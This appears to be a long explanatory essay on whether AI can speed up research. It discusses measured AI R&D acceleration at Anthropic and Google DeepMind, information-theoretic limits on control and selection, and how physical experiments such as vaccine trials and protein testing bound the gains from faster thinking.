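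The comparison also sets aside the parts of experiments that must run in sequence. With 50 years, AutomatedCorp could seemingly run a five-year training job on 50,000 chips. The real company would have to finish that job in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, and the author tells readers to assume that it can. If the training can't be split across that many chips, the researchers must run something smaller or wait. A three-month training run would take more than 12 years of their thinking time.

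### Measurements from the laboratories

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that automating part of the work need not speed up the whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on one of the company's models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI already wrote most of the company's production code. AI was taking over some components of the research, but people remained involved.

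Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both accounts could be true. Google had released newer models in the meantime, and AI can be a major help at several stages while people or experiments still set the overall pace. The October report is more informative about that pace because its finding covers the whole process, whereas Kavukcuoglu described one contribution to it.

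Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, seems to have sped up more. Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. They examined performance data for released and unreleased models, records of training computation and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

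The estimated factor of two ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the factor compares Anthropic's pace of AI development with its average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also overstate progress on messier work.

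Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Even the evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had been more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, so the disagreement was largely about whether the speedup was above or below two.

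That threshold matters because Anthropic's safety policy calls acceleration "dramatic" when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this condition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

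METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a doubling in the speed of progress is too small to show where a ceiling lies. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With chips held fixed and α at 0.5, the production function gives the same speedup for 3.5 times as much research labour at ρ = −0.2 or nine times as much at ρ = −1. Progress could still become another 18 times faster in the first case, but the laboratory has almost reached its limit in the second. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing how much research labour the AI had added.

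Employees' answers are a poor guide to how much AI research must wait for its own computer experiments. In May 2026, METR objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer the researchers' speed-up from the amount of code Anthropic produces. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and each piece of code also needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and reading results. Instant coding could then at most double their output of code. A larger increase would mean that coding can partly replace the other work, or that the additional code is less valuable. As an example of the second possibility, a commenter described a company that tests many more product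 ideas because code is easy to produce, but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

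## How much must an optimizer observe before it can steer?

AI researchers run experiments because they can't work out every result by thinking. Thinking is also not enough for any other optimizer when the right action depends on facts it does not yet know. A thermostat, for example, must measure the temperature to switch correctly between heating and cooling. Information theory limits how much an optimizer can achieve with a given amount of observation, but the limit has an important exception and is easy to overstate.

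### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, who made Bremermann's limit well known, studied regulators such as thermostats. In the 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby described regulation as a game. A disturbance picks a row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. *Ashby Ch 11 — Requisite Variety*, a retelling of the chapter, uses this table:

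| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator that wants the outcome a can always get it by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, it can no longer turn disturbance 3 into a. With only α, it has to accept all three outcomes. No column contains the same letter twice, so each response can turn only one disturbance into a. In any table of this kind,

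number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

This is the *law of requisite variety*. *Variety* means the number of possibilities or the logarithm of that number, and using the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for *buffering*, which removes variety without any response from the regulator, just as a thick wall evens out the temperature indoors. It gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet usually finds food and escapes poisons.

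Besides having enough responses, the regulator needs information about which one to use. If it has all three responses but can't observe the row, it does no better than with α alone. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) connected the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

### What observation adds to blind action

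In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a more general limit. (This is the Seth Lloyd of the one-kilogram computer.) They measured uncertainty about a system by its entropy in bits. If all the possible states are equally likely, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number. Their theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_closed is the reduction in uncertainty that a controller achieves when it observes the system before acting. ΔH_open is the largest reduction it could achieve without observing the system. I(X;C) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits the controller has learned about the system's state.

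In the simplest example, a controller can either flip a bit or leave it alone. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, flipping it without reading it leaves those odds unchanged. A controller that reads the bit first can flip a 1 and leave a 0 alone. The bit then always ends up as 0, so observing one bit has removed one bit of uncertainty.

Suppose a machine has 20 unknown on-off switches, giving about a million equally likely states, or 20 bits of uncertainty. The controller's actions only rearrange these states, so blind action removes no uncertainty. An 8-bit sensor divides the states into 256 groups of 4,096. The controller can choose a different action for each group and move every group onto the same 4,096 states, but it cannot merge two states within a group. At least 12 bits of uncertainty therefore remain. If blind action could remove 3 bits, the minimum would be 9 bits.

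If a noisy sensor misreads each switch independently 10% of the time, its eight readings provide only about 4.2 bits of information.

### A speed limit on steering

The theorem covers one round of observing and acting, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes explicit. Over many rounds, only new information counts. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) showed that correlated measurements can't reduce entropy by more than the same number of independent ones. This gives a speed limit:

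fall in uncertainty per second ≤ fall from blind action + new, relevant bits observed per second.

The machine with 20 switches therefore needs at least three readings from its 8-bit sensor. If the sensor gives one reading a month, the third arrives two months after the first, however fast the controller computes.

The limit also sets a minimum for N, the number of rounds in the formula for wall-clock time. On the ten-switch panel, the lamp that guides the search supplies one bit per try. The lamp that lights only for the full solution supplies about 0.01 bits on the first try, because it will almost certainly stay off.

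Some systems produce new uncertainty while the controller works. Touchette and Lloyd analysed the logistic map, a simple model of chaos in which each value x leads to the next value rx(1 − x). With r at 4, a small error in x doubles on average at each step, which adds one bit of uncertainty. A controller that can only adjust r slightly must therefore receive at least about one new bit per step to hold x within a small interval. If the system takes 1,000 steps per second, a sensor that supplies 900 bits per second is too slow, even with a better computer.

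### When no observation is necessary

A blind action can be very powerful if it drives many starting states to the same end. A freezer turns a tray of water into ice without measuring any molecules, and a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the side. Touchette and Lloyd note that their one-bit controller would need no information if it could use such an action. In the 20-switch machine, a lever that pushed every switch down would remove all 20 bits of uncertainty.

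Landauer's principle sets a minimum heat for such a reset, but for 20 bits that minimum is tiny, so the loophole takes little energy wherever a suitable action exists. A foundry can cast thousands of identical parts without tracking any atoms. Somebody first had to design the mould, which required knowing how metal behaves but not where each atom was.

Reducing uncertainty also differs from achieving a goal. A controller could remove all uncertainty about a machine's state by forcing it into the worst one. If an operator already knows that a lamp is off, switching it on improves the outcome without reducing any uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires the ability to limit entropy, but that this ability isn't enough. Their theorem therefore doesn't directly limit bits of optimization, which measure how rare a good outcome would otherwise be.

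### Can one observed bit unlock many bits of optimization?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether observing N bits could ever add more than N bits of optimization. He measured optimization by how many bits an onlooker could learn about the optimizer's randomly chosen goal from the outcome, rather than by how rare the outcome is. An optimizer that can produce any of 1,024 outcomes on request scores 10 bits.

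The conjecture is false. Suppose an optimizer sends a 1,000-bit message, which gets through only if its last bit matches a hidden bit. Otherwise the outcome is all zeros. An optimizer that can't see the hidden bit succeeds half the time and scores about 500 bits. One that can see it always succeeds and can choose the other 999 bits freely, so it scores about 999 bits, a gain of about 499 bits of optimization from observing one bit.

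Wentworth's stronger counterexample is a channel that carries a million bits but is locked with a random 50-bit password. Each extra bit of the password doubles the chance of guessing the rest:

| Password bits known | Average bits of optimization |
|---|---|
| 0 | about a billionth |
| 30 | 1 |
| 40 | 1,000 |
| 49 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 |

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Someone who guesses the password wrong is certain to get a row of zeros, which isn't the desired outcome. Knowing the password lets someone choose the outcome but doesn't make it more certain.

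Knowing how to open a lock is useful only if somebody has built the lock, but modern societies contain many such arrangements, including bank accounts and computer networks, where a small observation can sometimes have very large effects. Knowledge of natural laws gives similar leverage. A chemist who learns which catalyst to use for making ammonia can apply that fact in every factory. The speed limit therefore applies to how fast an optimizer can remove uncertainty about a system's state, and no general rule converts an observation rate into a maximum rate of optimization.

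### How fast can natural selection learn?

Natural selection gets information about genes only from which organisms survive and reproduce. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that this makes selection very slow. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection keeps one in eight, which provides 3 bits of information. He estimated about one bit per generation for mammals, shared by the whole gene pool.

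He then calculated how much useful DNA this could protect from copying errors. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million per generation, and he assumed that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. One bit of selection could then maintain at most about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes, compared with the 3 billion bases in the human genome.

Yudkowsky's own simulation contradicted his argument, and he added a warning to the post. In Wei Dai's rewrite of the program, the amount of information that selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which could allow the whole genome to be useful. Yudkowsky explains in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* that the argument overlooked that one death can remove many mutations. The least fit animals carry more harmful mutations than average, and sexual reproduction keeps producing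 new combinations for selection to sort.

The physicist David MacKay had already found a similar effect in 1999. In his model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In a random population, this number varies by about √G/2 between individuals. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.4√G, or 4,000 sites if G is 100 million. Parents then mix their genes, which restores most of the variation, so selection can repeat the step.

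Those 4,000 sites amount to only about 2 bits of optimization in the first generation, because about one random genome in five has at least that many good sites. Later generations gain more bits because they reach increasingly rare genomes. The population can fix nearly all G sites in a number of generations proportional to √G, so the long-run average is also of order √G bits per generation.

Robert Worden, whose 1995 paper was the source of Yudkowsky's speed limit, rejects MacKay's model. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to that paper, Worden (2022) maintains that a species whose pairs have N offspring on average gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. He counts only information expressed in the body or behaviour. For example, a species with only blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown. His main objection to MacKay's model is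 that the effects of genes don't simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, however good the others are. This criticism is fair, but it does not prove Worden's limit, and he concedes that his derivation was not rigorous.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound:

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

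Here N is the population size, and C measures in bits how much fitness varies within the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The bound can be N times higher than the early limits, but only if selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection is wasteful because it makes a gene spread quickly, when only its eventual success matters. Kimura and Worden derived stricter limits because their models left out chance.

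For a human-like population with N at 10,000 and C at 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could in theory specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions can reverse earlier gains. One bit per generation isn't a law, though it may reasonably describe much of evolution. A larger population tests more gene combinations at once, so selection can accumulate more information in the same number of generations.

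### What could three frames of video reveal?

An observation can also contain much more information than a person learns from it. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a fictional world full of Einsteins that receives a signal from the stars at one bit per second. After about seven weeks it has 4.2 million bits, which form a single picture. Further pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. Scientists work out the physics of the senders' universe from the first few pictures, and their descendants eventually outwit the senders.

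Yudkowsky used the story to argue that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third video frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the theory it rated most likely. He accepted that one bit of observation cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but he argued that people come nowhere near this limit.

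His ideal reasoner uses *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every theory that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. A theory that takes 1,000 more bits to write than another starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less weight, and 1,000 bits of evidence in its favour make up the difference. A single picture contains millions of bits, but they help only if the two theories predict different pictures.

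A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in 2023 that the apple provides almost no such evidence. The first frames might show that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate downwards, but later frames mostly repeat this. The same motion would occur if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulled on everything. To explain it by attraction between masses, the AI would have to assume a huge unseen object below the picture.

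Seeing two apples would not settle the matter. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their gravity would move each about a nanometre in ten seconds. (Titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because the calculation doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze would push an apple billions of times harder than this gravity does. To measure the attraction, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind. The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are smaller still, and astronomers needed precise observations of Mercury and of starlight passing the Sun to find them.

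Titotal also revealed that the apple and grass pictures in the essay were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. Titotal takes him to mean that the AI would give relativity a fairly high probability, but "a hypothesis under direct consideration" could mean much less. A mathematician can invent the equations, and so consider the hypothesis, without seeing an apple fall. On the stronger reading, titotal has the better argument, because no amount of thought can recover a difference that the camera did not record. Yudkowsky is still right about the more general point that people overlook much of what they could learn from their data.

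### Enough data, but too little computing

An optimizer may be unable to find an answer even when its observations determine it. Suppose a spy has 48 characters of a message and the same characters encrypted with a 256-bit key. Almost certainly only one key fits, so the spy needs no more data. But if the cipher has no weakness, even a one-kilogram computer running at Bremermann's limit could not test all the keys in any useful time.

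Solomonoff induction would take infinite computing power. Even Bremermann's hypothetical Earth-sized computer could list all possible programs only up to about 39 characters long. A practical reasoner therefore has to find good theories in other ways, as people do when they reuse mathematics that worked elsewhere.

Faster chips and better methods could help with the cipher or the search for theories, but not with the apples. Prior knowledge helps with both kinds of problem. An AI trained on physics books doesn't have to rediscover relativity, because it can use measurements that people have already made. But if nobody has recorded whether a new drug damages the liver, the AI needs an observation whose result depends on whether the drug does.

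## How much do physical experiments slow discovery?

Researchers have to test a new drug for liver damage in cells, then in animals and finally in people. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for the results of each test. The researcher may be able to find a quicker experiment or do without one, but writers on AI disagree about how often that is possible.

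### Where the time goes

Experiments are slow for four main reasons. The durations for living things in this table come from Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by the chief executive of Anthropic, who used to work in biology:

| Cause of delay | Example | Typical time | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process itself | Growing bacteria or other cells | Days, sometimes weeks | The organism's chemistry |
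| | Experiments on animals | Months or more | The same |
| | Experiments on people | Years, or decades for long-term effects | The same |
| Handling and shipping | A laboratory's report on one compound | Four days | Staff, robots and schedules |
| Scarce instruments | Data from a bigger particle accelerator | A decade or more | Money and construction |
| Rules and caution | Ethics approval | 50–138 days | People's decisions |

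Even the process being studied rarely runs as fast as physics allows. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters of DNA. Two sets of enzymes copy it from a single starting point in opposite directions, at roughly 1,000 letters per second each, so one copy takes nearly 40 minutes. (Fast-growing bacteria divide every 20 minutes by starting the next copy before they finish the last.) Faster enzymes are physically possible, but a researcher studying this bacterium has to wait for the ones it has.

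Chemists have more freedom. Many reactions go two or three times as fast when the temperature rises by 10 degrees, and a chemist can heat a flask, whereas a biologist can't heat a mouse. Making the sample smaller also helps. A molecule that spreads through a liquid by diffusion covers a distance x in a time of about

t = x²/2D,

where D is about 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for a small molecule in water. Crossing a centimetre takes 14 hours, but crossing a tenth of a millimetre takes five seconds.

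Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a contract laboratory's measurements of a compound's structure and purity. The measurements took about 13 minutes on two instruments. A chemist usually needs up to an hour to interpret such results, and Claude interpreted the raw files in 23 minutes. The laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. The chemistry did not require most of that wait, which was partly due to the laboratory's chemists analysing one molecule at a time and doing other work in between.

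### A vaccine that took two days to design

Moderna's Covid vaccine shows how the causes combine. Its mRNA gives the body's cells instructions for making one of the virus's proteins, so that the immune system learns to recognize that protein. Stephen Hoge, Moderna's president, says in UCSF's *Stephen Hoge, MD ’03* that a team designed the vaccine in one hour. Gigafact, a fact-checking site, gives the dates up to the first injection, and Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) divides the same period similarly. The causes in the last column are a rough judgement.

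| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, after the virus's genetic sequence appeared | 11–13 January | 2 | Thinking |
| Making the first batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 | Chemistry and handling |
| Testing and shipping it | 7–24 February | 17 | Quality rules, handling |
| Review, then the first volunteer's injection | 24 February–16 March | 21 | Rules, recruitment |
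| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 | Immune response, caution |
| Large trial and US authorization | 27 July–18 December | 144 | Waiting for infections, caution |

Instant design would have saved two of the 342 days. Even so, people in the industry were astonished by how short this timeline was. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told Fortune (2020) that reaching the large trial in six months had "never happened before".

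The large trial had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus. If the vaccine works, nearly all cases occur among those who received a placebo, so

waiting time = cases needed / (people on placebo × share who fall ill per month).

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine trial enrolled about 30,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. If 1% of that half fell ill each month, it would take a month to collect the roughly 150 cases that the trial was designed to count. Doubling the number of volunteers would halve this wait, but it would not shorten the four weeks between the two doses or the further two weeks before the trial started counting cases.

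Amodei thinks approving such vaccines, which took nine months, could arguably have taken two. Giving the two doses and waiting for them to take effect requires six weeks, which would have left less than three weeks for everything else. Meeting that schedule would probably have meant starting the large trial at once, and perhaps deliberately infecting volunteers to get cases sooner. Both are physically possible, but regulators would have had to accept much weaker evidence about side effects.

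### Ways to avoid the wait

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book warns that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, think experiments would delay such an AI much less than most people expect. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the book, they accept that a civilization thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not produce technology a thousand times faster. But they argue that a good enough thinker can avoid many tests and speed up others.

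Sometimes existing data contain the answer. Moderna's designers needed only an hour partly because researchers had spent years working on related coronaviruses and had learned how to hold the key protein in the right shape. Relying on existing data fails if nobody has made the relevant measurement. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with the same data.

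A simulation can replace an experiment when people know the governing equations and have enough computing power to solve them. AI systems already learn to control robots in simulation, according to the supplement. Living things are much harder to simulate. When biologists changed every letter of a virus's genome, leading AI models failed to predict the effects, according to Nature's *Mutating every DNA letter of a genome shows surprising effects* (2026).

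A simulation can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent searched for sequences of pulses that protect quantum sensors from disturbances. In 16 hours it scored about 10 million candidates on a simulated group of spins. The top-scoring sequence had an error 753 times smaller than that of the best published sequence, but it did worse than the published one when the team added small random differences between the spins, as real materials have. A lower-scoring candidate beat the published sequence in every condition they tried. These extra checks were also simulations, and the test on real spins had yet to take place.

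Many quick, unreliable tests can sometimes replace a slow, reliable one. If each test has a random error of size σ and all of them share a bias b, the typical error of the average of n tests is

√(b² + σ²/n).

Running a hundred tests instead of one reduces random error tenfold but doesn't reduce bias. If mice react to a drug differently from people, testing more mice gives a more precise estimate of the drug's effect in mice but doesn't correct for that difference.

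Researchers can also combine tests. If exactly one of eight drugs kills cells, three dishes are enough to find it. The researcher leaves one drug out of every dish and adds each of the others to a different combination of dishes, so the pattern of cell death identifies the toxic drug. But if two of the drugs are toxic, or if two harmless ones are toxic together, the pattern can point to the wrong drug. The method saves time only if the researcher already knows roughly how the system behaves.

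Another approach is to measure something that changes sooner than the outcome of interest. Amodei would like a reliable chemical sign of ageing, so that researchers could test a drug against ageing without waiting decades. But researchers usually have to run the slow experiment at least once before they can trust an early sign to predict the later outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because they reasonably assumed that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. In a large American trial, patients taking the drugs died more often than those who weren't.

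Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building faster equipment. For example, the AI could order a single bacterium that makes every drug the AI wants to test, instead of ordering the drugs separately. They also suggest a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that the AI doesn't have to wait for human assistants. These bacteria would reduce handling but wouldn't grow any faster, and engineering them would first take rounds of experiments. Bacteria also can't make every drug, and a cell forced to make many foreign molecules often grows slowly or dies.

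The last suggestion is to build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. Vaccine makers did a version of this in 2020 when they produced millions of doses before the trials finished, accepting that they might have to throw them away. This works well when there are only a few possibilities. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties have 1,024 combinations, though, and one design can rarely suit them all. Some choices also exclude each other. For example, a patient can't receive both a high dose and a low one. And the method fails if the truth is something nobody has thought of.

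### Relativity and the human genome

The first of the supplement's two historical examples is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, nobody tested the theory on new data for eight years, until the solar eclipse of 1919, but the wait did not delay any real progress. They argue that careful thinkers could already see the theory was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

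The eight years seem to start in 1911, when Einstein first predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight, but that prediction was half the correct value. He didn't finish the theory until November 1915, so the actual wait for a test was about three and a half years. Astronomers tried to measure the bending during an eclipse in 1914, but war and cloud prevented them. An accurate measurement then would have contradicted his 1911 prediction.

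Mercury is a better example for their case. Einstein needed no new observation to learn that his theory gave the right orbit. But astronomers had tracked the planet for well over a century to measure a discrepancy of 43 seconds of arc per century, about one eightieth of a degree. Later thinkers can reuse old data without waiting, but only because others have already spent the time collecting it.

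Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilization with spaceflight could test general relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. This would test the effect of gravity on time, but Einstein derived that effect years before he completed the theory, so rival theories of gravity can predict it too. Only other measurements, such as the bending of light, can distinguish between them.

They also say that engineers gave the first GPS satellites two clocks, only one of which was corrected for relativity. This is slightly inaccurate. On a test satellite launched in 1977, the engineers left a correction for relativity switched off for about 20 days, saw the clock gain time at almost exactly the predicted rate, and then switched the correction on. This is still a good example of building for two hypotheses, but the engineers had only two to allow for and could choose between them with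 a switch.

Their second example, the Human Genome Project, set out to read all of a person's DNA. It took 13 years instead of the planned 15 and cost $300 million less than its $3 billion budget. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to people who kept noticing what was slowing them down and fixing it. Sequencing centres went from about 10% of the genome to about 90% in roughly 15 months, ending with the draft of June 2000. That was a little before the project's last two years, when Yudkowsky and Soares say most of the work was done.

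This supports the claim about handling and instruments. Better machines, robots and software removed nearly all of the delay once laboratories had them. But the genome was unusually well suited to this approach, because laboratories could cut it into pieces, read thousands of them at once, and didn't have to wait for anything to grow old or fall ill. They couldn't read the most repetitive 8% until 2022, because that required instruments that could read much longer stretches of DNA.

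### The returns to intelligence

Amodei approached the same question as an economist might, by asking how much a task gains from more intelligence. An air force with too few planes, for comparison, gains little from more pilots. Besides the speed of the outside world and the need for data, he listed three things that can limit a very intelligent system. Some systems are chaotic, so even a superb predictor could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Laws and customs forbid some actions, and physics makes others impossible, such as unstirring a pudding.

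He nevertheless predicted that powerful AI would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He argued that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive most of the field's progress, and that these depend more on talent than on laboratory time, since the same few people often make several of them. His main example was CRISPR, a bacterial defence system now used to edit genes. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realize they could use it that way.

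A lack of data delayed the discovery of what CRISPR does, and slow analysis may have delayed it further. The first strong clue came in 2005, when researchers compared pieces of CRISPR with public databases and found matches to viral DNA. Even a cleverer biologist could not have done this in 1990, because few viral sequences were available. Once the databases held enough of them, someone who searched faster might have found the matches sooner. Researchers then needed experiments to confirm what the matches suggested, and more experiments to turn CRISPR into a tool.

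Amodei was "very skeptical" that a century of progress could happen in one year, yet open to the idea that a thousand years' worth could happen in five to ten, which would be at least as fast on average. Both positions follow from his view of delay. Suppose that developing a drug takes three successive six-month rounds of animal experiments and then a one-year trial, or at least two and a half years in total. With enough laboratories, a thousand projects could finish in that time, but none would finish in the first year.

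He also thinks that AI could shorten trials by inventing better drugs. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to

(natural variation between patients / effect of the drug)².

A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. According to Amodei, much of the slowness of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that extend life by a few months. This seems right about the time spent recruiting patients and collecting results, but even a trial of a highly effective drug must run for two years to detect a side effect that takes that long to appear.

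One critic, in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objected that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are impossible to speed up or get round. Amodei had partly conceded this, writing that intelligence would increasingly find ways round them, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. Both sides therefore agree that clever researchers can shorten most waits, but they disagree about how soon, since finding a substitute for a slow experiment may itself require slow experiments.

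Amodei has largely kept this position. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI, which allowed for delays from the physical world. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reports that Anthropic, his company, aims to make research and development in the life sciences ten times as fast, which matches his forecast. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that many parts of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operations than on scientific ability.

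Anthropic's work on protein design shows how laboratory testing limits the time saved by faster thinking. Claude designed small proteins meant to attach to 15 targets, which is often a first step towards a drug. Specialists usually need weeks or months to design proteins for each target. Claude worked on all the targets for 48 hours in one set-up and on each separately for at least 24 hours in another. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 worked, covering 14 of the targets. Testing such designs still takes weeks, so a project that once spent four weeks on design and four in the laboratory would now take a little over four weeks.

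Better designs can also reduce the number of rounds of testing. Between 23% and 35% of Claude's designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with the usual 10–15%. If each design has an independent 10% chance of working, about 35% of ten-design batches fail completely and the team has to start again. If each has a 35% chance, only about 1.3% of batches do. But failures cluster on difficult targets. For one bacterial protein, none of Claude's 90 designs was confirmed to work, and a larger batch might have done no better.

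Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested the proteins, rated Claude as at least equal to experts at running the design software. It also asked whether AI could now cure all diseases and answered, "Well no, not yet." Researchers still have to test whether a protein that attaches to its target is safe and useful in a body.

### Mathematics without a laboratory, biology with one

In mathematics, an AI can check its own work entirely on a computer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks,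 the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Anthropic had already noted in August that most recent AI discoveries came in fields where people can check results quickly. Reed and colleagues explain that experimental physics is different because a physicist's model is usually an approximation, and only measurements show whether it is good enough. A proof checker, by contrast, can judge a proof completely. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) draws the same contrast with biology.

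A search that Anthropic announced in September 2026 combined both kinds of work. The company asked Claude to look for new systems containing a *reverse transcriptase*, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The search ran for 21.5 hours across 949 agent sessions. The agents worked through a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins, found about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, and gave human scientists 19 reports.

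One report described a system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a gene for an enzyme, a second gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, a layout that resembles CRISPR. An agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw sequence. Human scientists then found that the virus produces separate short pieces of RNA from the repeats. In earlier data from one virus, these pieces made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection.

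The virus therefore probably uses the repeats for something, but the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those pieces of RNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the function as unknown when the company updated the page on 28 October, five weeks after the announcement. Five weeks is short by the standards of CRISPR, too short to tell us much about how long the answer will take. But 950 agents could not work out the function from the sequences alone.

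Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the finding was new. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. The team had studied these enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

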